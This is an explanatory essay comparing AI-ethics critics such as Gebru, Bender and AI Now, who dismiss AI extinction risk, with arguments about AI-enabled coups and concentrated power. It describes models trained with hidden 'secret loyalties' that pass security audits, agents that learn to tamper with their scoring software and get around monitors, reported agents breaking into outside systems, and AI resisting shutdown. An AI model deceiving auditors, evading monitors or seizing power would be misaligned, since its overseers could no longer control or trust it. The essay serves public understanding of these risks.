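# AI ethics critics who reject misalignment risk but warn of corporate AI power

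## Who are these critics, and what do they say about extinction risk?

A loose network of researchers and advocates studies how automated systems discriminate, how little their makers disclose, and who is held responsible for the harm. The field has several names, including "AI ethics" and "FAccT" (fairness, accountability and transparency); "fairness and accountability tradition" covers all of them. Its best-known figures include Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who runs the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR); Emily M. Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington; and Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal. The AI Now Institute, a policy research organization, is also part of the field. Most of these people think it very unlikely that AI will escape human control and kill everyone, and several say that talk of that danger distracts from harms AI already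 causes. They also think AI is giving far too much power to a few companies and states.

These critics reject misalignment risk but warn of corporate AI power, two views that seem at first to fit together awkwardly. Someone who finds AI systems faulty and oversold might be expected to worry less about the companies that sell them. Other people fear concentrated power because they expect AI to become very capable and to obey whoever runs it, so that a company or a president could act without the cooperation of employees, officials or soldiers. The critics may share that reasoning, or they may reach a similar worry through concerns about markets, surveillance and labor. Their statements about extinction are a sensible place to start, because a person who denies that AI will turn on us may mean either that it will do what its owners want or that it has no will of its own.

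### Alignment, misalignment and concentrated power

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its operators intend. Suppose a bank sets up an AI assistant to handle complaints and wants it to refund fees charged in error. An assistant that refunds only those fees is aligned. But if the bank trained it to close as many complaints as possible, and it learned to tell customers that a refund is on its way when it isn't, it is misaligned, because the bank didn't want that. Misalignment risk is the risk that a much more capable system pursues aims its operators did not intend and does serious harm, at the extreme killing all humans.

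Power concentration happens when a small group gains control, without effective checks, over decisions that affect everyone. It would happen if one company supplied the AI assistant used by nearly every bank, hospital and benefits office, and alone decided whom the assistant serves and what outsiders may inspect.

Alignment in this sense doesn't depend on whether the operator's intentions are good. If a bank wants its assistant to talk customers out of money the bank owes them, an assistant that does so is aligned. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) defines alignment in its glossary as the degree to which a system does what "we" want, and adds that people contest what "we want" means. It also warns that the word can be a euphemism, for instance when someone calls a biased decision about a person's job or credit a mere misalignment.

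"Existential risk" is also ambiguous. People who work on alignment generally use it to mean human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The critics often use it to mean a threat to the existence of a particular person or community. The headline of Democracy Now!'s 2026 interview with Gebru, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight*, for example, relies on this ambiguity.

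### From face recognition to language models

The alignment community has its roots in problems that control theorists posed in the mid-twentieth century. The critics' tradition, by Bristow and colleagues' account, grew out of research on algorithmic bias, critical theory, and science and technology studies, the social study of how people make and use technology. An early landmark was *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Gebru tested face-analysis software that was already on sale. The software's error rates were markedly higher for women of color than for white men, according to taz's *Alternativer Nobelpreis*.

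Whittaker, who was then at Google, founded AI Now at New York University with the scholar Kate Crawford in 2017. Gebru joined Google and led its ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. The tradition's formative dispute with a technology company took place there.

The quarrel was over *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a paper by Bender, Gebru, the linguist Angelina McMillan-Major and Mitchell. It is about large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots. These programs learn from vast amounts of text to produce likely sequences of words. Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026) summarizes the paper's warnings that the models are expensive, harm the environment and tend to promote racism. The "parrot" of the title is a program that puts plausible words together without understanding what they mean.

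The Right Livelihood foundation says that Google asked Gebru to retract the paper or take her name off it, and fired her when she refused to do so without certain guarantees (BOL News, *Pakistani human rights lawyer wins ‘Alternative Nobel’ award*). But Google said in 2020 that she had resigned. According to taz, more than a thousand employees accused the company of discrimination and demanded an explanation. Google dismissed Mitchell early in 2021, and she moved to Hugging Face, a company that hosts and shares AI models.

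About a year after leaving Google, Gebru founded DAIR, a group of academics, activists and engineers. It aims to build an alternative to the centralized, profit-driven way large companies make AI, not to abolish AI. Well before the public argument about extinction began, at least two of the paper's four authors had seen a company decide what its own researchers could publish. That experience is reason enough to worry about corporate power, without any prediction about whether future AI will be obedient.

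AI Now has since made corporate power its main theme. *Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025), the institute's survey of the industry, argues that putting AI products everywhere gives the companies power beyond their wealth, and that AI is "being used on us" as well as by us. Gebru and Whittaker each contributed to it or gave feedback. So did a member of the UK government's AI Security Institute, which suggests that the critics are less cut off from people working on AI safety than their rhetoric can make them sound.

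### The letters of spring 2023

On March 28, 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 2,000 people signed within three days, including Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and the number later passed 30,000. In the letter, reproduced in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), the signatories raised concerns about jobs and asked, "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" They also wrote that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders," a concern the critics share.

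The drafters had cited *Stochastic Parrots*, but Mitchell, who co-wrote it, objected to their letter. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, she said it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT4," and that ignoring present harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have." She also thought the letter's priorities served the institute's supporters. The institute's largest listed donor was the Musk Foundation, which gave it about €3.5 million in 2021, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*.

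Gebru, Bender, McMillan-Major and Mitchell wrote a formal reply, which DAIR (2023) published on March 31. It is still the best short statement of the critics' position. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to tell synthetic media from real, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They called the letter's "powerful digital minds" imaginary. They attributed the letter's focus to longtermism, which gives great moral weight to people who will live in the far future, and described it as a dangerous ideology that ignores the harm AI does today.

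They listed three such harms. Companies exploit workers and take data on a huge scale to make products that enrich a handful of firms. Synthetic media is spreading rapidly, reproducing oppression and degrading the information people rely on. Power is concentrating "in the hands of a few people," which worsens inequality.

The reply describes the concentration of power as something companies are doing now, out of a "profit motive," and never says that it depends on AI becoming more capable or more obedient. It also says that accountability lies "not with the artifacts but with their builders." This is close to the tool view, on which AI systems have no aims of their own and every harm traces back to people and organizations. Someone who holds the tool view has no need to ask whether the machine will obey. It is less clear whether that makes the view a version of the expectation that alignment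 will be easy, and the reply does not settle the question.

They wanted the law to make companies disclose their training data and model designs, and to hold builders responsible for what their products generate. They also wanted the people AI affects most to have a say, including migrants subject to automated border surveillance and workers who filter disturbing output. They thought academics enjoying an "AI summer" had no more right to decide than executives, since most of those academics depend on Silicon Valley for money.

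A second text, published on May 30, was a single sentence stating that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority," alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signatories. They included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the leading developers. According to an introduction, people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and the signatories hoped to open up discussion.

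The critics responded within hours, with different objections. In Vice's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses ‘Risk of Extinction’*, Bender said the whole thing looked like "a media stunt" that made the technology seem more powerful than it is and drew attention to "scifi scenarios." Sasha Luccioni, a climate researcher at Hugging Face, objected to the comparison, saying millions of people were already suffering from pandemics and climate change, while the destruction of humanity by AI was "very hypothetical." Deborah Raji, a computer scientist and Mozilla fellow, asked why a problem should need to be existential "in order to matter," without addressing how likely extinction was.

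### How far the critics agree

Luccioni's objection and Raji's question are both compatible with some risk of extinction. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), who share much of the critics' outlook, were more explicit in an essay published the same day, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* They granted that recent advances had perhaps raised the probability that some future system will "go rogue and wipe out humanity," but ranked that danger below others they considered as important and far more urgent. They argued that if the signatories really believed current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among them should shut down their data centers at once and hand everything over to governments. Since most signatories presumably thought runaway AI was still some way off, they reasoned, it made sense to deal first with inequality and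 with the loss of freedom under power-hungry governments and unscrupulous companies.

Their argument about power also differs from the one in the DAIR reply. They wrote that any harm a rogue AI might do is far more likely to come earlier from a "rogue human" with AI's help, and that history suggests the greatest risks come from people who use a technology to gather power and wealth. The claim about rogue humans depends on AI being useful to the person who commands it, so it is closer to the argument based on obedient machines than anything Gebru or Bender wrote that spring.

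Mitchell has gone furthest toward accepting part of the worry about misalignment. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed* (2025), which she wrote with Luccioni and two colleagues, examines AI agents, which are systems built on an AI model that take many steps and use software tools with little human supervision. The paper sorts agents by how much control the user gives up, and argues that the risks to people, including risks to human life, grow with the system's autonomy. It warns about losing control of a machine but does not predict extinction. In one respect Mitchell's remedy is stricter than the pause she criticized in 2023, because the signatories of that letter wanted a six-month delay, while she and her colleagues want nobody to build a fully autonomous agent at all.

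Whittaker is also wary of agents, but for different reasons. In the debate recorded in Open to Debate's *Transcript*, she argued against trusting them with personal information. She pointed out that an agent booking a birthday party needs the user's contacts and credit card, and must be able to control the browser and in effect impersonate the user. It would need all that access even if it followed every instruction exactly.

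Gebru and Bender are among the most sceptical of these critics, and Gebru's position has changed little. In June 2026 she told Satyanarayana, in *Timnit Gebru* (2026), that her own field was "corporate-driven and sloppy" and that researchers skip basics such as keeping test data out of the training data. On September 30 the Right Livelihood foundation gave her one of its four awards for the year, often called the "Alternative Nobel." Right Livelihood's *2026 Announcement* (2026) honors her for "challenging concentrated power in artificial intelligence" and for pioneering technology rooted in justice and human agency, but does not mention extinction.

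*The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026) reports that President Trump and the leaders of several AI companies signed a set of voluntary safety standards the day before Gebru appeared on Democracy Now! on October 1. She told the program that executives market "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent while they lobby to police themselves. She described this as "regulatory capture," in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. According to the program's summary, she called claims of existential risk overblown. That is slightly softer than the "imaginary" of 2023, but a summary is weak evidence that she changed her mind. In a later CNN interview, reported by Fakti.bg, she said that hypothetical scenarios about autonomous machines draw attention away from discrimination and the power of a few large companies.

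### Are there really two camps?

Bristow and colleagues call it a caricature to sort everyone into an "ethics" camp that cares about present harms and a "safety" camp that cares about future catastrophe, as press coverage has tended to do since 2023. The labels "near term" and "long term" fit these concerns poorly, because bias and inequality will be around for a long time and loss of control could do serious damage within a decade. People on both sides worry about competitive pressure and weak accountability, distrust the companies' promises, and support many of the same policies.

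The deepest difference they find is probably over how likely AI that nobody can control is. Alignment researchers generally expect such systems to become possible if development continues, while the critics think the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future, if not zero. The two sides also differ in values. Alignment researchers tend to count up the interests of the greatest number, including future generations, and the critics give priority to people who already carry the heaviest burdens. On this account, a critic could come to believe there is a modest risk of extinction and still put other work first, which is roughly the position Lazar, Howard and Narayanan reached.

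It is harder to say how many people want the gap closed. Bristow and colleagues believe that only a minority reject bridge-building, but they offer no survey as evidence, and some of their references are confidential. Bender also disputes the story of a split, but she is less conciliatory. The title of her July 2023 essay, *Talking about a 'schism' is ahistorical*, suggests that she does not see the two sides as a single community waiting to reunite.

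They list many questions on which people in the field disagree, including whether the concentration of power in AI companies is antidemocratic, which they treat separately from the question of uncontrollable AI. People's answers to the two may correlate, but many hold combinations that fit neither stereotype. The signatories of the pause letter, for example, apparently feared both rogue AI and the companies that build it, since they objected to "unelected tech leaders."

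## What is the easy-alignment argument for worrying about who controls AI?

The "rogue human" whom Lazar, Howard and Narayanan feared in 2023 needs an AI that follows orders. The easy-alignment argument starts from the expectation that AI will do so: it will probably obey its operators, so the main danger is who the operators are. Rulers and owners have always depended on other people, who can refuse, stall, strike or talk to the press. Obedient machines that did the same work would remove that check. In steps:

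1. AI becomes able to replace the people whose cooperation rulers and owners now need, such as soldiers, officials and engineers.
2. It does what its operators want.
3. A small group controls it.
4. So that group can take power, or keep it, without anyone else's consent.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines the most sudden version, in which someone uses AI to seize a state. *Extreme power concentration* (Hadshar, 2025), written for the careers-advice organization 80,000 Hours, also covers slower routes through wealth and control of information. Because Hadshar worked on both, their agreement is not independent confirmation.

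### Replacing the people who can refuse

Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, civil servants to carry out orders and a workforce to pay for them. Davidson and colleagues think mature democracies rarely have military coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. A plotter has to overcome that loyalty in many people at once, but would not have to persuade anyone if robots and drones fully replaced human troops.

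A plotter might not need to automate the whole army. 80,000 Hours points out that 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Small forces can win when others stand aside because they fear bloodshed or think the outcome is already settled. A plotter with very capable AI could add to the confusion. But neither country was a mature democracy, so these cases are weak evidence about how easily one would fall.

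A military might buy machines that obey one person. Davidson and colleagues note that a head of state is often the formal commander, and so has a respectable reason to demand obedience. It is also hard to specify in advance when a machine should refuse an order, and officers may not trust it to judge. In a war or near-war, they may deploy the machines before anyone has settled when they should refuse.

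Officials can also restrain a president, because they use discretion in carrying out instructions and sometimes refuse or blow the whistle. Replacing them with obedient AI would remove that restraint, which is most worrying in bodies meant to check the president, such as electoral commissions. Governments leave many of their legal powers unused because they lack staff. Cheap AI labor would let a leader use those powers, for instance by enforcing minor laws only against opponents.

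The economic version of the argument doesn't depend on a coup. Human labor earns about half of world GDP, roughly $50 trillion a year by 80,000 Hours' estimate. If AI did most work better and more cheaply, much of that money would go to whoever owned the AI, and strikes would achieve little because workers would have nothing valuable to withhold. Governments now have a selfish reason to keep citizens healthy and content, because such citizens work harder, pay more tax and rebel less. That reason would disappear if AI companies paid most of the taxes. Davidson and colleagues compare this to the "resource curse," the tendency of governments that live off oil or minerals to become less accountable to their people.

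In an interview with Qureshi for 80,000 Hours, Hadshar imagined an America that still holds elections, where the candidate with the nicest handouts wins and voters are happy because they are getting rich, while a few oligarchs settle foreign policy and investment and shape what people believe. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who used to lead a team testing alignment at Anthropic, takes a similar view of the long run. His central claim is in the title of his 80,000 Hours Podcast interview, *David Duvenaud on why 'aligned AI' would still kill democracy* (2026). But his version is broader, because the "gradual disempowerment" he describes could leave AI systems in charge, with no human elite.

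The argument requires AI that can replace most people, and nobody knows when that will arrive. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which AI researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. For automating all occupations, the forecast gave the same odds by 2116. The questions are so similar that the 69-year gap makes it hard to put much weight on either answer. The argument could still matter well before either date, because a ruler only needs to replace enough people to stop depending on the rest.

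### Why control might fall to a few

If everyone had equally good AI, rivals could keep one another in check. Davidson and colleagues give three reasons to expect fewer leading projects: training costs are rising, governments may merge projects for security, and AI may begin to do AI research itself. The last could matter most, because each improvement would produce a better AI researcher, which could make the next improvement faster. A company that was a few months ahead when this began might end up far ahead of its competitors.

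It would also have a very large workforce. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group, that by 2030 the biggest AI company will be able to run about 10²³ calculations a second. Estimates of the rate needed to match a human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI were as efficient as the brain, the company could run the equivalent of between one million and ten billion human workers. Even one million would be a very large staff for one chief executive. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, 80,000 Hours notes, and its leaders needed those people's cooperation.

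Access could narrow inside the company as well. Executives may have good safety reasons to keep the strongest models from the public and most employees, but still keep access for themselves. Many researchers now need those models to do their jobs. Once AI does the research, the company can do without the researchers, and there may be nobody left who would notice if something were wrong.

Davidson and colleagues think easy alignment makes "secret loyalties" plausible. An AI system with a secret loyalty appears to serve the institution that uses it but works for somebody else, like a spy. In their scenario, a chief executive first replaces employees with AI that openly obeys him. He then tells it to build a next generation that is secretly loyal to him, and that generation passes the loyalty on to its successors. Eventually the company supplies AI to the military, the systems pass every security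 test, and he can order them to stage a coup.

When Davidson and colleagues wrote, researchers had already trained models to hide their aims, but the deception was basic and easy to find. Detection will also improve. Auditors could test a model in thousands of situations, examine its internal workings, or look for traces of a secret loyalty in its training data. Davidson and colleagues accept this, but worry that auditors won't get enough access, or will have much weaker AI than the company they are inspecting. Whether secret loyalties are a serious danger may therefore depend as much on how far ahead the leading company is as on how hard it is to hide a loyalty in a model.

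Someone with far better hacking tools than everyone else could also disable some of an army's autonomous weapons and take over the rest. Or a company with automated factories could secretly build its own military force. This is the only one of their military routes that doesn't require the armed forces to have widely adopted AI first.

The argument could fail in several places. 80,000 Hours concedes that capabilities may level off, that automated research may speed progress up only a little, and that competition may keep comparable systems in many hands. Courts, voters and the press will also fight to keep the power they have. Hadshar answers that checks and balances evolved over centuries to work at human speed, and may not work in a world of fast AI workforces. This seems like a good reason to worry, but it doesn't provide a probability. Davidson and colleagues also decline to estimate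 how many powerful people would try to seize a state if they could.

### Davidson's parallel with AI takeover

When Davidson announced the report in an online post, also called *AI-enabled coups*, he set its reasoning beside the standard story of a misaligned AI seizing power:

| | AI takeover | AI-enabled coup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Humans develop superhuman AI | Humans develop superhuman AI |
| 2 | The AI is misaligned and seeks power | A small group controls the AI |
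| 3 | The AI seizes power for itself | The AI seizes power for the group |

The two arguments differ only in the second step, which also changes who benefits in the third. Anyone who believes that superhuman AI could overpower a government for its own ends should readily believe that it could do so on a person's behalf. Someone who doubts that AI will ever be that capable has reason to dismiss both arguments.

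A misaligned AI trying to take power has to get around the people supervising it, whereas a human plotter starts out in charge but has to be able to trust the AI with the coup. The two cases can overlap, since many scenarios, as 80,000 Hours acknowledges, would leave power partly with people and partly with AI.

### The argument as a product

The argument needs several things to be true together, so it helps to write its probability as a product. Let C be the development of AI capable enough to replace the people rulers depend on. Let A be the alignment of this AI to its operators. Let K be capture, meaning that a small group controls the AI and uses it to take or keep power without others' consent. Then the probability of all three is

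P(C) × P(A given C) × P(K given C and A).

Suppose the chance of sufficiently capable AI is 0.5, the chance that it is aligned is 0.8, and the chance that a few people then capture it is 0.2. With these numbers, which are invented for illustration, the chance of all three is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.08, or 8%. If the chance of alignment is only 0.2, the result drops to 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.02, or 2%. Someone who lowers their estimate of alignment this much should think this path to concentrated power is four times less likely, while presumably worrying more about AI that takes power for itself.

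The 8% and 2% leave out the chance that a few people seize power with AI that only appears to be aligned. Davidson and colleagues think such a coup could well succeed until the AI took over from the people who had used it. Suppose the chance of capture with misaligned AI is 0.05, again an invented figure. Including it raises the 8% to 8.5% and the 2% to 4%, so the total falls by about half as alignment gets harder, instead of by three quarters. If the chance of capture were 0.2 with either aligned or misaligned AI, the total would be 10% however hard alignment turned out to be.

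The argument therefore depends heavily on whether misalignment would deter people from using AI to seize power. 80,000 Hours expects that people would be less willing to do so if they feared the AI might turn on them, and Davidson and colleagues say much the same about obviously misaligned AI. Hidden misalignment would not deter anyone, so the link between easy alignment and fear of AI's operators is strongest if alignment failures are easy to see.

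### Fearing both the machine and its owner

Many people who make this argument are not especially confident about alignment. 80,000 Hours ranks a takeover by power-seeking AI as its top problem. Davidson and colleagues say alignment "might prove easy or difficult" and that coups are a risk either way. In his post, Davidson called AI-enabled coups comparable in importance to AI takeover but much more neglected. Some writers on concentrated power assume that alignment to operators is more or less solved, while admitting that this is a lot to assume. They do so to study what would come next, not to predict it. None of these writers goes as far as the strict form of the easy-alignment argument, which holds that the operators are the main danger.

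The two fears can also conflict. Davidson had written that coups would deserve attention even if a human takeover were only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover. A commenter on the post objected that, on those numbers, a human takeover might be worth welcoming if it ended the race that makes an AI takeover likely. The best reply in the thread was that a coup attempt would make it very easy for misaligned AI to take over. Most people would oppose the plotter, so he couldn't easily use them to supervise the AI and would have to trust it to hand power back.

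### Obeying an operator and serving the public

An AI can be aligned to its operator and still work against nearly everyone else, like the bank's assistant that talks customers out of their money. Suppose a president orders autonomous drones to surround the legislature. Drones aligned to him would do it, while drones built to serve the public's interest, or just to obey the law, would refuse. The two kinds might be equally capable and reliable. In terms of the product, building the second kind would lower the chance of capture without requiring weaker or less predictable AI.

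Secret loyalties make even the word "operator" ambiguous. If a general's robot army secretly answers to a chief executive, it is misaligned for the general because it doesn't pursue what he intends, yet perfectly aligned for the chief executive.

It is also hard to say what serving the public would require when people disagree. In a constitutional crisis, a court and a president may each claim that the law is on their side. Davidson and colleagues point out that if the AI follows the intentions of whoever wrote its rules, that author gains far too much power. If it defers completely to a committee, the committee could stage the coup. One commenter on Davidson's post preferred AI that people can adjust, because AI with fixed values might lock in a terrible mistake, but whoever can adjust it then has the power that the argument is about.

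## On what grounds do the critics reject extinction from misaligned AI?

Gebru, Bender and the AI Now Institute think AI falls far short of what the easy-alignment argument requires, which is machines good enough to replace an army and dependable enough to trust with a coup. They give four reasons for rejecting extinction from misaligned AI: language models are too weak to cause it, the models have no aims that could turn against us, nobody has tested the claim by the methods engineers use for other dangerous systems, and the idea comes from an ideology the critics distrust.

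The argument they reject runs roughly as follows, in the version that Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) give in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*:

1. People can't specify exactly what they want an AI to do. King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and then couldn't eat.
2. Whatever goal the AI ends up with, it will probably adopt "instrumental goals" that help it get there, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources.
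3. An AI that can improve its own design may soon become far more capable than people.
4. When its operators notice that something is wrong, it resists their attempts to switch it off or change its goal.
5. By then it is too capable for them to win.

Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organized the pause letter, but this is a fair summary of what alignment researchers say. The critics make their own case mostly in interviews, letters and book chapters, so any list of its premises is a reconstruction.

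### Recombined text and the "myth" of AGI

The argument from capability goes like this:

1. A language model can only recombine what people have already written.
2. Such a system can't reach human-level general intelligence, however large it gets.
3. An AI would need at least that much intelligence to escape control and kill everyone.
4. So language models won't do it.

Bender and Alex Hanna, a sociologist at DAIR, make the case for general readers in their book *The AI Con* (2025), which treats "AI" largely as a sales term. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* (2025) draws on Bender and the political scientist Henry Farrell to argue that AI cannot create and can only "reflect, compress, even remix" what humans have made.

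The institute calls AGI a myth partly because its meaning keeps changing. The term dates from 1997, when it distinguished general AI from "expert systems," programs that followed hand-written rules in one narrow field. OpenAI and others adopted it in the 2010s, first to mean a machine that would rival human intelligence and later, according to the institute, for marketing. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft reportedly defined AGI as AI that can make $100 billion in profits. In Prospect, the science writer Philip Ball similarly argues that AGI is a loose collection of commercially useful and perhaps achievable abilities, and that it is "scientifically meaningless" as a description of human intelligence.

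As evidence that current methods are limited, AI Now cites a March 2025 survey of nearly 500 researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Of those who answered, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, and 84% said that the neural networks behind large models were insufficient to achieve it. AI Now also points to the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s. The US government spent a billion dollars on it in the hope that more computing power and data would bring general advances in AI, but the program failed to meet its own goals.

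The survey shows that only a minority of these researchers expected scale alone to produce AGI, which is relevant when executives call AGI imminent. But someone could agree with both statements and still expect AGI within ten years, from neural networks combined with something else. Respondents may also have understood "AGI" differently, which is the vagueness AI Now complains about.

The survey is also from early 2025, and models have improved a lot since. AI Now criticized FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, as a poor proxy for the industry's promises because it tests only narrow questions with definite answers. In July 2025 the best model solved about 5% of its hardest tier. By September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version of that tier, and Epoch AI, which runs the test, had declared it saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall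 of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

METR, which evaluates AI models, uses tasks closer to ordinary work, mostly in software. It records how long they take a skilled person and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put that length at about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, from 2023, and more than five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025. METR later corrected its method, which lowered recent figures by up to a fifth. In May 2026 it estimated 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that its tasks can't measure reliably beyond 16 hours.

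These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that recombining human text can produce only limited abilities, but they don't show that AGI has arrived. Mathematicians already know the answers to the FrontierMath problems, so a near-perfect score isn't evidence that a model can cure cancer, and this part of AI Now's complaint still holds. Epoch also had to correct errors in 42% of all the FrontierMath problems, which lends some support to Gebru's description of the field as sloppy. A model that succeeds half the time is far from dependable, and neither measure shows whether a model would resist being switched off.

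The critics' argument is weakest where it moves from how a system works to what it can do. Ball mentions Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, as an example of mere number-crunching that nobody should mistake for a mind. That seems right, but Deep Blue still beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. A machine doesn't have to be intelligent "in the way that humans, or even bumble-bees" are, in Farrell's phrase, to beat people at something that matters. It's also not obvious that a machine must match people at everything, which the third premise assumes. Great skill at breaking into computers might do a lot of harm on its own.

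A critic can reply that killing everyone takes much more than mathematics and hacking, because it requires acting in the physical world against people who fight back. This is probably the best defense of the third premise, but it is about how hard humanity is to kill and would apply equally to a machine that did understand what it was saying.

### Does a machine need aims to turn against people?

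The tool view doesn't depend on AI being weak. It would rule out a rebellion even by very capable systems:

1. AI systems have no aims of their own.
2. Only something with aims of its own can turn against people.
3. So AI systems can't turn against people, and responsibility for any harm they do lies with whoever built, sold or used them.

In their 2023 reply, Gebru, Bender and their co-authors make the part of the argument about responsibility, and other writers make the rest. *AI doom threats obscure the reality of our hacky computer systems*, a TechCentral.ie column written after the 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems, flatly states the first premise, that AI "cannot decide anything as it lacks a mind," and concludes that it cannot decide to wipe out humanity. *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own*, a 2026 Los Angeles Times commentary on the same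 incidents, argues that the systems' handlers controlled them throughout, encouraged their behavior and then stopped paying attention.

A related complaint is that the language used to describe AI is misleading. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute (not the Margaret Mitchell involved in the argument at Google), thinks words like "thinking" and "understanding" have often misled people about AI, according to the Los Angeles Times. The same is true of "rogue." Readers who are told that an AI went rogue picture a disobedient machine, but if they are told that a company gave software access to the internet and didn't watch it, they ask who was in charge. Boyan Milanov of AI Now took the second approach in October 2026, when he blamed AI companies for failing to apply standard cybersecurity protocols, according to the AI Now Institute's *Press* page.

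But "aims" can mean two things. It can mean wishes, which are presumably what people deny when they say AI has no mind. Or it can mean a pattern of behavior in which a system adjusts to changing circumstances in ways that keep leading to the same result. A heat-seeking missile has aims only in this second sense, since it turns to follow a swerving aircraft without wanting anything.

The argument for extinction depends only on the second sense. Suppose a company trains an agent by giving it tasks, scoring the results, and strengthening whatever steps led to a high score. If the agent can reach the software that does the scoring, changing that software may raise the score more than doing the task. Training then strengthens the tampering. If a monitoring program sometimes interrupts the tampering, getting around the monitor also raises the score, so training strengthens that too. The company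 now has software that works around its supervisors, even though nobody asked for this and the agent doesn't wish for anything. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* describes the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 in similar terms, as agents exploiting security gaps "in pursuit of a testing goal."

The argument works only if "aims" changes meaning between the first premise and the second. The first premise is plausible if aims are felt wishes, but the second is then false. Treating aims as a pattern in behavior makes the second premise more plausible, but then the first is false of at least some agents.

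In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, a text from AI Now, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) seem to concede that people can lose control of a machine without aims. They insist that AI is not itself a weapon but a function that supports or automates decisions, and they criticize the "speculative ascription of autonomy" to models. But they warn that security flaws in military AI could lead to unlawful targeting and "a loss of human control." They mean faulty or hacked systems, not machines pursuing a goal, and losing control of a single military system falls far short of extinction.

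Critics who see AI as a tool can still be right about who is responsible for the harm it does. A dam has no aims, and if it bursts, we blame the engineers and the owner. But we would also want to know beforehand that it was going to burst. Seeing AI as a tool can settle who is to blame, but not whether AI can get out of control.

A better reply is that the argument from instrumental goals doesn't show that trained models have long-term goals. Staying switched on would be useful for almost any long-term goal, but it is of little use to a system that works for an hour to raise a test score and then stops. Researchers can investigate whether models pursue anything persistently enough to resist correction, and the answer may change as companies build agents for longer tasks. A critic who makes this reply can therefore no longer settle the matter by pointing out that software has no mind.

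Melanie Mitchell has also given a different reason for doubting extinction. In a 2024 interview quoted by Swoboda and colleagues, she said she didn't believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values, such as the view that killing everyone is wrong. Unlike the tool view, her argument involves a machine that cares about something, and it is closer to an expectation that alignment will be easy. The Midas problem is an objection to it, because a system might understand what people value and still pursue what its training rewarded.

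### What would count as a safety test?

Heidy Khlaaf, AI Now's chief AI scientist, has a background in auditing safety-critical systems. Her work has ranged from drones to nuclear power plants, according to the AI Now Institute's *Heidy Khlaaf* page, and she led the safety evaluation of Codex, a programming model, at OpenAI. She and Myers West, one of the institute's directors, object that AI companies have adopted the vocabulary of safety auditing without its methods.

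In safety engineering, a system is safe if it keeps the risk of harm below an agreed level in a particular use. For example, at the strictest of four common grades, a safety function may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed. A developer shows that a system is safe with a "safety case," a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for one application in one environment. Khlaaf and Myers West point out that aviation authorities certify particular designs against particular requirements, and that no test exists for a "generic" vehicle.

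Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres had applied the same idea to AGI in a 2024 paper. Engineers can evaluate systems with specific applications, they wrote in an abstract that the Center for Genetics and Society reprints, but "undefined systems like 'AGI' cannot be appropriately tested for safety." The reasoning is simple:

1. To test a system for safety, you have to know what it is for.
2. AGI isn't for anything in particular.
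3. So nobody can test it for safety.

A tester of the bank's complaints assistant can list the kinds of complaint it will handle, the mistakes it might make and what each would cost a customer. OpenAI's charter, as quoted in Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, describes AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work." It is hard to see how a tester would begin such a list for systems described this broadly.

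This argument is a good reason not to trust a company that says its general-purpose model is "safe." It is weaker as an argument against misalignment risk, because testing a system for its intended use may miss what happens when it does something else. Khlaaf and Myers West partly anticipate this objection. Their definition of safety includes harm that arises from what the system is meant to do, and they think evaluations of a model's capabilities can be constructive when testers adapt proper safety methods to them, though not as a substitute for a safety case.

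The second half of the engineering argument concerns claims about extinction. In November 2026, by AI Now's summary of a WIRED article, Khlaaf contrasted "unsubstantiated extinction claims" with the existing field of risk assessment. The data scientist Sebastian Benthall explains what such an assessment would require. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, uses a standard formula:

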